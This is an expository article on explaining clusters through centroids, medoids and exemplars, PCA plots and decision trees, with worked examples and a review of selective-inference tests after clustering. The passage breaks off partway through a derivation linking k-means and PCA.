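# Explaining clusters with centroids, two-dimensional projections and decision trees: what each leaves out and when it can be trusted

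## What clustering returns and what an explanation of a cluster has to say

Clustering sorts unlabelled items into groups so that the items in one group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Doctors cluster patients and biologists cluster cells, usually because they have many measurements of each but no settled list of types. In classification, by contrast, the analyst already has the groups, and a program learns from labelled examples to put new items into them. Clustering derives the labels from the data, but these labels are only group numbers. If patient 17 is in cluster 2 and patient 18 is in cluster 3, the analyst still has to find out what the members of cluster 2 have in common.

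Analysts usually explain clusters by reporting an average member of each one, plotting the data in two dimensions, or training a decision tree to predict the cluster labels. Each of these is much simpler than the data, so it leaves something out. How much that matters depends partly on how the algorithm formed the clusters.

### Features, distance and a small example

A feature is one measured property of a data point, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene, so a data point is a list of numbers. A distance measures how different two data points are with a single number. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

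The choice of features can determine which clusters an algorithm finds. *Data Clustering* (Jain, Murty and Flynn, 1999), a survey of the field, describes points that lie along a curve, all about equally far from the origin. If the features are the horizontal and vertical positions, many algorithms would break the curve into pieces. If one feature is the distance from the origin, the same points form a single tight cluster.

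An example dataset has sixteen points with two features. Group A consists of the points (t, t) for t = 0, 1, ..., 7, and group B of the points (t, t+4) for the same values of t. The groups form two parallel diagonal rows, with B above A. Neighbours within a row are 1.41 apart, and the closest points in different rows are 2.83 apart. Most clustering algorithms return a partition, which puts every point in exactly one cluster, and the obvious partition here is A and B.

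### k-means and its cost

The best-known clustering method, k-means, does not return that partition. The analyst fixes the number of clusters, k, and the method looks for k centres that make the following sum, the k-means cost, as small as possible:

$$\phi = \sum_{x} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

Here x runs over the data points and C is the set of centres, so each point contributes its squared distance to the nearest centre. A lower cost means tighter clusters. Finding the best centres exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search on large data, so programs use a shortcut that Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, lay out. It starts from k arbitrary centres and alternates two steps:

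1. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the centroid of its points, that is, to their feature-by-feature average.

The program repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from the points to their centres. The assignment step moves a point only to a nearer centre. The averaging step puts each centre at the centroid of its points, which is the best location: for any other location z, the sum of squared distances is larger by the number of points times the squared distance from z to the centroid. Since n points allow only finitely many partitions, the procedure must stop, though not necessarily at the partition with the smallest total. Plain k-means has no guarantee on how far its total is above the minimum. Arthur and Vassilvitskii improved the starting centres by picking each new one with probability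 proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already picked. The expected total is then at most 8(ln k + 2) times the minimum.

A good start does not help k-means recover the two rows in the sixteen points. Suppose the centres start at the centroids of rows A and B, (3.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 7.5). With each point assigned to its own row's centre, the sum of squared distances is 168. In the first assignment step, (6, 6) and (7, 7) move to B's centre because it is nearer, and (0, 4) and (1, 5) move to A's for the same reason. The centres move to (2, 3) and (5, 8), and the sum falls to 96. Then (5, 5) and (2, 6) also switch clusters, the sum falls to 85.5, and nothing changes after that. One cluster holds the five lowest points of A and the three lowest of B, and the other holds the rest. No other division into two clusters has a lower sum, so k-means has found the best solution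 by its own criterion, and that solution splits both rows.

The border between two k-means clusters is always straight and lies halfway between their centres. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) points out that methods of this kind can therefore return only convex clusters, which have no bends or hollows. A straight line does separate rows A and B, but k-means still doesn't return them because it minimises the squared distances from points to their cluster centres, and these are large in long clusters. *Demonstration of k-means assumptions*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows the same effect on 1,500 points. It stretches three round blobs into ellipses, and k-means with k = 3 no longer returns the three blobs.

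Other methods group connected points. Single-link clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest each other. On the sixteen points it makes all the merges at distance 1.41 before any at 2.83, so when two clusters remain, they are A and B. Still others group points in dense regions. One of these, DBSCAN, which Ester and colleagues introduced, can find clusters of arbitrary shape.

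### Scoring a partition with the silhouette

With several partitions of the same data to choose from, analysts often turn to the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

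and it lies between -1 and 1. Near 1, the point sits well inside its cluster. Near 0 it lies between two clusters, and near -1 it would fit better in the other one. The average over all points scores the whole partition.

Rousseeuw's example used students' ratings of how dissimilar twelve countries were. When set to produce two clusters, an algorithm that builds clusters around representative countries put India with China, Cuba, the USSR and Yugoslavia. India's score was -0.04, which places it between the two clusters. The average score over all countries was 0.28 with two clusters and 0.33 with three, the highest for any number of clusters.

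The score favors certain cluster shapes. Rousseeuw recommended it for compact, clearly separated clusters and noted that averages of distances work best when clusters are roughly spherical. Among the sixteen points, (7, 7) is on average 5.66 from the rest of row A but only 4.52 from row B, so its silhouette in its own row is -0.20. Over all sixteen points, the score is about 0.20 for the two rows and about 0.45 for the halves that k-means makes, so an analyst who picked the partition with the higher score would pick the wrong one. A single outlier can also produce a high score. Rousseeuw warned against taking such a score at face value, as when seven identical points and one distant outlier, split into two clusters, average 0.88.

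### Three questions about a cluster

A reader who asks for an explanation of a cluster may want to know what rule the algorithm used to assign points to it, which features distinguish its members from the other points, or whether the group exists in the data at all.

The k-means algorithm assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. This rule is short and exact, but it is not much use to most readers because the distance combines all the features. *Interpretable Clustering*, a survey by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), gives the example of loan applicants grouped by age, gender, income and credit score. Even if the groups are well separated, it may be unclear which of those attributes drives the separation. The survey also notes that readers want different things from an explanation. A physician studying a disease mostly wants to know which characteristics go with a higher risk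 of having it, whereas a data scientist may have to explain why each patient was placed in a particular group.

To find which features set a cluster apart, we have to compare it with other clusters, and sometimes no single feature is enough to separate them. Rows A and B have the same values on the horizontal feature, 0 to 7, and overlap from 4 to 7 on the vertical feature. The difference between the two features separates them, because it is 0 everywhere in A and 4 everywhere in B. The halves that k-means makes are much easier to describe, since one tends to be low on both features and the other high on both, but they miss the rows. A reader who judged clusters by how easily they can be described would therefore be misled.

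An explanation of a cluster is most likely to skip the question of whether the group exists, because describing a group assumes that it does. Jain and colleagues point out that clustering algorithms produce clusters whether or not the data contain any, and Rousseeuw made the same complaint about methods that always return k groups. For example, k-means with k = 2 would split an evenly filled square of points into two halves, each with a centroid and a tidy description, but with no gap between them. In classification, one can compare a program's output with the true labels. Hu and colleagues note that clustering has no such labels, so the evaluation of an explanation has to rely on internal consistency, statistical significance and whether experts find the result plausible.

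### The three usual explanations

The oldest explanation of a cluster is a representative point, usually the centroid. Centroids are quick to compute and easy to show as rows of a table. For example, cluster 2 might have an average age of 61 and an average blood pressure of 148. The centroid need not be a real data point, so a cluster of households can have an average of 2.4 children. When analysts need a real data point, they use the medoid, the one with the smallest total distance to the other members of its cluster. In k-means, the full set of centroids is also the assignment rule, because each point goes to the cluster with the nearest centroid, whereas in single-link clustering or DBSCAN the centroids are only a summary computed afterwards.

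A projection is a two-dimensional plot of data that have many features, usually with one colour per cluster. PCA (principal component analysis) finds weighted sums of the features along which the data vary as much as possible, and a PCA plot uses the first two sums as its axes. t-SNE and UMAP are neighbour embeddings, which place the points so that each point's near neighbours stay near, and their axes don't correspond to any feature. Projections are popular because a person can look at them and see groups. Jain and colleagues remark that people compete well with clustering algorithms in two dimensions but have trouble forming any intuition in more, and a projection is supposed to help by reducing the data to two.

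A decision tree states the clusters as rules. In a threshold tree, every question compares one feature with one number, and each answer leads to another question or to a cluster. In an example from Hu and colleagues with three clusters and two features, a point is in cluster 1 if its second feature is below 2.5. Otherwise, it is in cluster 2 if its first feature is above 3, and in cluster 3 if not. The common method, as *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes it, is to run any clustering algorithm, treat its labels as the truth, and fit a tree that predicts them. Such a tree is called post-hoc because it is fitted after the clustering is finished. The natural measure of its quality is agreement, the share of points that the tree puts in the same cluster as the algorithm did. The tree both gives a rule and names features, which neither a centroid nor a plot does as directly. However,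 every leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which Jain and colleagues had already listed as an important limit on such descriptions.

### The diagnosis of Bertsimas, Orfanoudaki and Wiberg

*Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Trees* (Bertsimas, Orfanoudaki and Wiberg, 2018) criticises all three explanations, with medicine in mind, where researchers have to justify their decisions to patients and limit their liability. It argues that centroids work when clusters are compact or isotropic (equally spread in every direction) but fail when they are elongated, and that PCA plots obscure how the clusters relate to the original variables. It accepts that trees fitted afterwards delineate the clusters explicitly, but objects that the clustering step doesn't favour clusters a tree could describe. Its proposed algorithm, ICOT, makes the leaves of a tree the clusters and adjusts the tree's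 splits to raise the silhouette score or a similar measure. The longer journal version, *Interpretable clustering: an optimization approach* (2020), also starts from the complaint that standard algorithms give little insight into why a point belongs to its cluster.

The 2018 paper tests only part of this claim. Its experiments compare ICOT with k-means and with post-hoc trees, but do not test centroids or PCA plots as explanations. Jain and colleagues criticized centroids in almost the same words in 1999, also without an experiment, and suggested describing a long cluster by a collection of its boundary points instead. The remark about PCA is one sentence long and does not cover t-SNE or UMAP. The complaints about centroids and PCA concern how well a reader can recover the shape of a cluster or the features behind it, while the complaint about trees concerns how the clusters were formed.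 None of the three addresses whether the clusters are real.

The complaint about trees has also lasted the longest. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026) repeats that the tree may fail to reflect the actual cluster structure because clustering and tree building happen in separate frameworks. This complaint covers two problems. The first is that a tree may misdescribe the clusters it imitates. Agreement measures this directly, so an analyst who reports it has largely dealt with the problem. The second is that the algorithm may have settled on clusters that no short tree can describe, when a slightly different partition would have been nearly as tight and far easier to describe. Agreement alone cannot reveal this, so the analyst has to build the second partition and compare the two on k-means cost or silhouette score. How much worse the describable partition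 turns out to be depends partly on mathematics and partly on the data.

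## Theory: what a centroid or other representative point keeps and discards

Bertsimas and colleagues complain that centroids fail for long clusters. We can examine this complaint with a little algebra, which shows exactly what the averages keep.

### The split of squared distance

Take n points with overall average m, and let cluster $C_j$ have $n_j$ points and centroid $c_j$. For a point x in that cluster, the step from m to x is the step from m to the centroid plus the step from the centroid to x. Squaring this and adding over the cluster gives

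$$\sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - m \rVert^2 = \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 + 2\,(c_j - m) \cdot \sum_{x \in C_j} (x - c_j) + n_j \lVert c_j - m \rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero because the deviations of a cluster's points from their own average cancel out. Adding over all the clusters leaves

$$\sum_{x} \lVert x - m \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 + \sum_j n_j \lVert c_j - m \rVert^2$$

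The first sum on the right is the within-cluster part, which k-means minimises. The second is the between-cluster part, which depends only on the centroids and the cluster sizes. The total on the left is the same for every partition, so minimising the within-cluster part also maximises the spread of the centroids, weighted by cluster size.

In the sixteen-point example the total is 232. For the two diagonal rows, 168 lies within clusters and 64 between them, so the centroids account for 28% of the total. For the halves that k-means returns, 85.5 lies within clusters and 146.5 between them, so the centroids account for 63%, and by this measure they summarise the wrong partition much better than the right one.

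The same algebra, applied to a single cluster, gives the earlier result that the centroid is the best single location under squared distance. But squaring gives distant points a lot of weight. Five people with incomes of 20, 22, 25, 28 and 205 thousand dollars average 60 thousand, more than twice what any of the first four earns.

### Different clusters with the same centroid

Each of these groups of eight points has its centroid at (3.5, 3.5):

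| Group | Standard deviation of each feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Row A: (0, 0), (1, 1), ..., (7, 7) | 2.29 | +1 |
| Row A with the second feature reversed: (0, 7), (1, 6), ..., (7, 0) | 2.29 | -1 |
| Four points at (0, 0) and four at (7, 7) | 3.50 | +1 |
| Seven points at (0, 0) and one at (28, 28) | 9.26 | +1 |

The first two groups run along opposite diagonals. The third consists of two subgroups, with no point closer than 4.95 to the centroid. In the fourth, a single outlier shifts the average so that it resembles no member of the group. A reader who has only the centroid cannot tell these groups apart.

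The simplest remedy is to report the standard deviation of each feature next to its average. This doubles the size of the table and distinguishes every group here except the first two, which differ only in their correlation. Adding correlations would distinguish those two, but 20 features have 190 correlations, too many for a short explanation. Even averages, standard deviations and correlations together can fail to reveal subgroups. For example, a feature that equals -1 for half the members and +1 for the other half has average 0 and standard deviation 1, the same as a feature with a standard normal distribution.

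### When the centroids are the assignment rule

For k-means, where the k centroids together are the assignment rule, the border between two clusters has a simple formula. A point x is closer to centroid $c_1$ than to $c_2$ exactly when

$$2\,(c_2 - c_1) \cdot x < \lVert c_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert c_1 \rVert^2$$

The rule compares a weighted sum of the features with one number, and the weights are the differences between the two centroids, so one centroid alone gives no border. K-means splits the sixteen points into halves with centroids at about (1.6, 3.1) and (5.4, 7.9), and with these two centroids the rule puts all sixteen points in the correct half.

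The rule is exact only on the features as the algorithm used them. Analysts usually divide each feature by its standard deviation before clustering, because otherwise the feature with the largest numbers dominates the distance. Suppose two published centroids are age 30 with an income of $40,000 and age 60 with an income of $42,000, and the standard deviations are 10 years and $20,000. On the scaled features, a 58-year-old who earns $40,500 is closer to the second centroid, at a distance of 0.2 against 2.8. In years and dollars, the same person is closer to the first, at 501 against 1,500. Anyone assigning new cases by centroid, as doctors can with published diabetes subgroups, therefore needs the scaling constants too.

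For clusters from another algorithm, the nearest centroid can give the wrong label. Rows A and B have centroids at (3.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 7.5). Because the first feature is the same in both, the nearest-centroid rule uses only the second and assigns a point to A when that feature is below 5.5. This misplaces the four points that changed clusters in the first k-means step, (6, 6), (7, 7), (0, 4) and (1, 5), so agreement is 75%. The difference between the two features does separate the rows, and it depends on both equally. But a reader who saw 3.5 twice in the table would conclude that the first feature doesn't matter.

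The rule works for any algorithm if every point lies within a distance D of its own centroid and any two centroids are at least 2D + γ apart, where γ is positive. By the triangle inequality, a point is then at least D + γ from every other centroid, so its own is the nearest. Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, built a theory on this condition for k-means and related methods. They point out that a partition can have almost the lowest possible objective value and still differ a lot from the right one. When the condition holds, the share of misplaced points is at most roughly (D/γ)² times the gap between the objective value achieved and the lowest possible. In the example, D is 4.95, so the centroids of the two rows would have to be more than 9.9 apart, but they are only 4 apart. What matters about a long cluster is therefore how far it extends compared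 with the distance to the next centroid.

### The average of many features

With many features, a cluster's mean can be far from almost every member, even when the cluster is perfectly round. Suppose the members have 100 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. A member's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 100 squared standard normal values, which averages 100 and has a standard deviation of about 14. A typical member is therefore about 10 units from the mean, and more than 99% are between 8 and 12 units away, so the members form a shell around the mean.

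Two typical members are about 14 units apart, so the centroid is closer to each member than the members are to one another. The centroid also has average values for every feature, while a typical member has about 32 features more than one standard deviation from the average. The chance that a member has no such features is less than one in 10¹⁶. Someone who takes the centroid for a typical patient or cell is therefore picturing one that practically never occurs.

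### Medoids, exemplars and criticisms

The medoid avoids this problem because it is a real data point. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanation by example, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) argue that real examples are plausible by definition, whereas generated ones may not be. The medoid is also less sensitive to outliers. For the five incomes, it is 25 thousand.

The medoid is less central than the centroid. Replacing the centroid with a randomly chosen member doubles the within-cluster sum of squares on average, so the best member at most doubles it. With 100 normal features and 1,000 members, the member closest to the mean is still about 8 units away, and using it raises the sum by about 60%. Medoids also take longer to compute. The straightforward method computes the distance between every pair of members, about 50 million distances for a cluster of 10,000 points,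 while the centroid takes one pass through the data.

A medoid doesn't show the shape of the cluster either. In row A, (3, 3) and (4, 4) tie for medoid, and so do (3, 7) and (4, 8) in row B. Whichever medoid the analyst picks for each row, assigning points to the nearest medoid misplaces at least two of the sixteen.

Another option is to show several real points per cluster. Davidson, Livanos and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* for data such as images and text, where the features are the outputs of a neural network and mean nothing to a person. They define one point as explaining another if the two are within a chosen distance ε, and a cluster's exemplars must together explain all its members. Their example is a cluster of photographs of Jacques Chirac, who looked very different as prime minister in his forties and as president after sixty. An average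 of the photographs would match neither period, but a few of them can cover both. They note that exemplars are rarely close to the centroid.

With ε = 1.5, each of the sixteen points reaches its neighbours in the same row but no point in the other row. Three exemplars then cover each row, for instance (1, 1), (4, 4) and (6, 6) in row A, and assigning every point to the group of its nearest exemplar labels all sixteen correctly. The reader still has to look at six of the sixteen points, though, and that share falls only in bigger or denser data. Covering each row with a single exemplar requires an ε of at least 5.66, which reaches far into the other row.

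Davidson and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of exemplars is NP-hard even for one cluster in two dimensions, because any fast method would also solve a hard problem about overlapping discs. Their approximation algorithm builds the clusters and chooses the exemplars together. It uses at most about log n times the minimum number of exemplars, and no cluster's diameter exceeds 2(D* + ε), where D* is the smallest achievable maximum diameter. A smaller ε gives tighter clusters but a longer explanation.

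If the analyst limits the number of exemplars, a second algorithm covers at least 63% as many points as the best choice could. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the points left over may be anomalies. An analyst can deliberately show such points as "criticisms", which are members that the chosen prototypes represent badly. In row A, the two members that the centroid represents worst are (0, 0) and (7, 7), and showing them beside the centroid reveals a long diagonal cluster. But the worst-represented points are often errors or rare cases, so they need a clear label to keep readers from taking them for typical members.

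All of these remedies share a weakness that Poché and colleagues describe for examples in general. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think their colour made them similar when the algorithm relied on their shape. A real point comes with all its features, but nothing shows which of them put it in the cluster.

### Why ordinary tests of the centroids mislead

Analysts often look for the features that matter by testing each one for a difference between clusters. They usually use a t-test, which divides the difference between two group averages by its standard error. A result beyond about 2 in either direction counts as evidence of a real difference, but only if the analyst chose the groups before seeing the data.

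The difference between two cluster means can be highly significant even when all the data come from one distribution. Suppose we draw 100 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and split them at the median, which is about what k-means with k = 2 would do. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about -0.80. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.60, since each half has lost one side of the distribution. The standard error of the difference is 0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.12, and the t statistic is 1.60 / 0.12, or about 13. The p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the groups had equal means, is around 10⁻²³.

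More data makes this worse, because the statistic grows with the square root of the sample size and reaches about 42 with 1,000 draws. Reporting the size of the difference instead of the p-value doesn't help much, because the two averages are 2.6 within-group standard deviations apart, which would normally look like a huge effect.

On the sixteen points, the t statistics are larger for the wrong partition. For the two features, they are 0 and 3.3 between the two rows, but 5.3 and 4.7 between the halves that k-means returns. This follows from the split of squared distance, because k-means picks the partition with the most distance between clusters and the least within them, which also makes t statistics large.

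Using fresh data does not fix the problem, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. In their example, the analyst clusters one half of the sample, gives each point in the other half the label of its nearest neighbours in the first, and runs the test on the second half only. The labels still depend on the values being tested. In the median example, splitting another 100 draws at the median of the first 100 would again give a t statistic of about 13.

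The problem is common in single-cell studies, where biologists cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) reports that the popular software package Seurat runs such tests with a note telling users to interpret the p-values cautiously.

### Tests that allow for the clustering

Gao and colleagues developed a test for clusters that come from hierarchical clustering, the family of merging methods that includes single-link clustering. Their solution is to compare the observed gap between two centroids only with gaps that would have led to the same two clusters. It works like this:

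1. Keep each point's deviation from its own centroid fixed, and slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centroids.
2. Find every gap at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
3. Assume that the two population means are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, given that the gap is among those found in step 2.

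The second step usually needs no repeated clustering, because for common ways of merging clusters the condition reduces to a set of quadratic inequalities. In one illustration, the observed gap is 4 and the same clusters are found at any gap of 2.8 or more.

The median example shows why this works. Assume the halves have equal population means, so that the observed gap of 1.60 has a standard error of 0.2. Suppose also that the clustering returns the same halves only if the gap is at least 1.58, because with a smaller gap some points near the median would switch sides. A gap of 1.60 or more has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but a gap of 1.58 or more is almost as unlikely. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 0.45, which is no evidence for two groups.

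Gao and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 150 points from a single group for each of several settings with 2, 10 or 100 features. The p-values from their new test were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be when there are no real clusters. They then grouped 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the new test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mix of three cell types, with 200 cells of each, both tests gave tiny p-values.

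Chen and Witten extended the test to k-means. Many sequences of steps can lead k-means to the same final clusters, and checking them all is impractical, so their test compares the data only with datasets that go through the same assignments at every step. In 3,000 simulated datasets with one true group, the new test produced false positives at the intended rate, while the ordinary test produced far too many. They also clustered 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six groups. The ordinary test gave extremely small p-values for every pair of groups, although the centroids looked alike. The new test gave mostly modest p-values, and the small ones mostly belonged to pairs that looked different.

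These tests miss many real differences. When Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length, their test correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59). But it also gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species. In those cases, the observed gap was close to the smallest gap at which the algorithm would still have produced the same clusters, which left the test little information for detecting a difference. A large p-value from these tests is therefore weak evidence that two clusters are the same.

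Both tests also require the variances and correlations of the features within a true group, which analysts have to estimate from the same data. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) showed that both natural estimates cause errors. Estimates from within the clusters are too small because k-means makes the clusters tight, and Chen and Witten's test then rejects 16.1% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%. Estimates from the whole sample are too large when real groups exist. At one separation between groups, the test then detected 18% of real differences, compared with 78% using the true values.

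Chen and Gao's test avoids the estimate. It randomly rearranges the points in the two clusters many times, keeping their overall average and covariance fixed. The p-value is the share of rearrangements that are at least as separated as the real data, counting only those for which the algorithm returns the same two clusters. Hotelling's T² measures the separation by comparing the variation between clusters with the variation within them. In the same comparison, the new test rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses and detected 99% of the real differences. It works with any clustering algorithm, because it only needs to rerun the algorithm on each rearrangement. Across their simulations of a single group, the ordinary test was wrong 85% to 100% of the time.

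They also clustered 72 leukaemia samples into three groups. One group was almost entirely acute myeloid leukaemia, and B-cell lymphoblastic leukaemia was the most common type in the other two. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻⁸ for all three pairs of groups. The new test separated the myeloid group from the other two (p = 0.005 and 0.015) but did not separate those two from each other (p = 0.32). It assumes normally distributed data, and it produced too many false positives on heavier-tailed data after average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their points. The analyst must also choose the pair of clusters in advance or test every pair, so testing only the two that look most different is not valid.

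Most of these tests compare whole centroids, while an analyst who wants to explain a cluster usually needs to know which features differ. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the approach to one feature at a time, for k-means and hierarchical clustering. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) had already proposed three tests for use after clustering. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) covers several pairs of k-means clusters, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) covers each merge in a randomised form of hierarchical clustering. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) covers clusters found in a neural network's internal representation.

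A different approach divides each measurement, rather than the sample, into two independent parts. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of the field, explains how this works for a normal measurement Y with known variance σ². The analyst draws random noise Z with variance σ²/4, clusters on Y/2 + Z, and tests on Y/2 - Z. The two parts are independent, so a point's label carries no information about the noise in the value under test. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) also divides the data this way, for counts with many zeros, which are common in single-cell data, and controls false positives after k-means.

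Dividing the measurements lets the analyst explore the first part freely, for example by trying several values of k and keeping the one that looks best. Neufeld and colleagues note that the tests that compare only datasets with the same clusters are unsuitable after such informal exploration, because they need a precise description of how the analyst arrived at those clusters. However, dividing the measurements makes the dataset to be clustered noisier, and the variance again has to be known or estimated.

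How much this matters depends on how distinct the groups are. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true difference only 37% of the time when there were no real groups, 86% when the groups were moderately distinct, and 91% when they were strongly distinct. The ordinary comparison of centroids is therefore least reliable when analysts are unsure whether the clusters exist and most need the comparison.

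## Theory: what a PCA plot keeps and discards

Analysts often check whether their clusters are real by looking for gaps between them in a PCA plot. Bertsimas and colleagues object that such a plot obscures how the clusters relate to the original variables. This objection is weaker when there are few features, because each axis is a weighted sum of the features and a short sum is easier to interpret. PCA also ignores the clusters when it picks the axes, so clusters that are separate in the full data can overlap in the plot.

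### How PCA builds its axes

PCA judges each weighted sum of the features by its variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. The procedure, which Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) review in *Principal component analysis*, has four steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each feature's average.
2. Decide whether to divide each feature by its standard deviation, as analysts usually do before clustering.
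3. Compute the covariance matrix S. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries hold the covariances, which measure how strongly two features rise and fall together.
4. Find the directions a, each of length one, that satisfy the equation below.

$$S a = \lambda a$$

These directions are the eigenvectors of S. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component, the next largest gives the second, and so on. The components are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the total variance of the features. Dividing an eigenvalue by that total gives the component's share of the variance.

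For the sixteen points, without scaling, the matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 5.25 & 5.25 \\ 5.25 & 9.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are about 12.87 and 1.63. The first component therefore holds 89% of the variance and the second 11%. The first is 0.57 times the horizontal feature plus 0.82 times the vertical one, after centring.

The same axes define the plane closest to the data. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Component Analysis*, explain this with a right-angled triangle. A point's squared distance from the overall average equals its squared distance within the plane plus its squared distance to the plane. The distance from the average doesn't depend on the plane, so the plane that captures the most variance also has the smallest total squared distance to the points. A PCA plot discards the distances to the plane.

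PCA projects each point perpendicularly onto the plane, so two points are never farther apart in the plot than in the (scaled) data. PCA can easily make several separate clusters look like one, which Jeon (2025), a dissertation on the reliability of such plots, calls a false group. But a gap in a PCA plot is never wider than the real distance between the points on either side. With neighbour embeddings such as t-SNE and UMAP, it can be.

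### Loadings and the loss for each feature

Statisticians call the weights in a component its loadings. Greenacre and colleagues give an example with 149 countries and five standardised indicators from the World Happiness Report. The first component has loadings of 0.56 for healthy life expectancy, 0.54 for social support, 0.50 for freedom to make life choices, -0.38 for perceived corruption and almost zero for generosity. Generosity dominates the second component, with a loading of 0.80. The two components account for 47.0% and 24.5% of the variance.

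We can use the loadings to calculate how much of each feature's variance the plot keeps. In this example, the two axes reproduce 82% of the variance in life expectancy, 78% in generosity, 77% in social support, 66% in freedom and 54% in corruption. Two countries at the same spot may therefore differ a good deal in corruption but probably not much in life expectancy. Centroids and neighbour embeddings do not provide this measure of what is lost for each feature.

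With few features, the loadings are often easy to interpret. Jolliffe and Cadima describe nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, where the first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. The first component's loadings all have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second contrasts a tooth's length with its height and width. The plot shows a compact cluster, which probably belongs to one early mammal species, and a broader group from a related but unidentified animal. The two groups differ mainly in shape.

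Bertsimas and colleagues' objection is much stronger for data with thousands of features. Greenacre and colleagues analysed the activity of 2,308 genes in 63 childhood tumours, so each axis of their PCA plot is a sum of 2,308 terms. Sparse PCA, a variant that forces most loadings to zero, left 103 genes on the first axis and 84 on the second, and lowered the share of variance in the plot only from 28.5% to 26.0%.

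### Variance is not separation

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), an introductory text, gives the usual intuition for PCA: directions with high variance tend to separate data points more clearly. This is true of individual points, since the variance is half the average squared distance between two randomly drawn points. It need not be true of groups. Rows A and B of the sixteen points look like this on the two components:

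| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 89% | 11% |
| Row A | -6.5 to 3.2 | -2.0 to -0.2 |
| Row B | -3.2 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Distance between the row centroids | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation within a row | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The rows overlap on the first component, where ten of the sixteen points lie in the overlap, but not on the second. The centroids are farther apart on the first component, but each row is so long in that direction that the rows still overlap.

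With only two features, a two-dimensional plot contains both components and loses nothing. But suppose the points also have a third feature with variance 3, unrelated to the other two. The component that separates the rows has a variance of only 1.63, so the third feature takes its place in the plot. The plot then keeps 91% of the variance, but the rows are mixed in it because everything that separates them is in the other 9%.

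In *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, Chang (1983) proved that, for data drawn from two normal distributions, components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily carry more of the distance between the two groups. In *Principal Component Analysis for clustering gene expression data*, Yeung and Ruzzo (2001) clustered real and synthetic gene data using the original measurements and then using subsets of the components. Using the components often made the clusters worse, and the first few did not necessarily capture most of the cluster structure. They advised against PCA before clustering except in special circumstances.

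### When the plot does show the clusters

PCA works well when the cluster centres are far apart compared with the spread inside the clusters and lie close to one plane. Suppose a dataset with 100 features has three equally large, round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and each centre is 6 apart from the other two. The variance is 7 in any direction within the plane through the centres, of which 6 comes from the differences between centres, and 1 in any direction at right angles to the plane. With enough data, PCA therefore finds that plane, and the plot has three clearly separate clouds.

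These clusters are much harder to see in the original distances than in the plot. Two members of the same cluster are typically 14.1 apart and two members of different clusters 15.4, because the random variation across 100 features is much larger than the difference between centres. The plot removes 98 directions that contain only noise. *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026) treats this as the harder case for clustering, in which two centres are closer together than a point typically is to its own centre, here 10. It also notes that when centres are close enough, the data may not reliably distinguish two clusters from one.

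The example depends on the clusters being round. If all three also stretched along some other direction with a standard deviation of 3, the variance there would be 9, and that direction would become the first axis, leaving only one axis for the three centres. The sample also has to be large enough. Jolliffe and Cadima report that when features far outnumber data points, the components from a sample can bear little resemblance to those of the population.

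### The link with k-means

K-means and PCA both work with squared distances, and Ding and He (2004), in *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis*, showed how closely they are related. Take two clusters with $n_1$ and $n_2$ points, n in all, and give each point a number:

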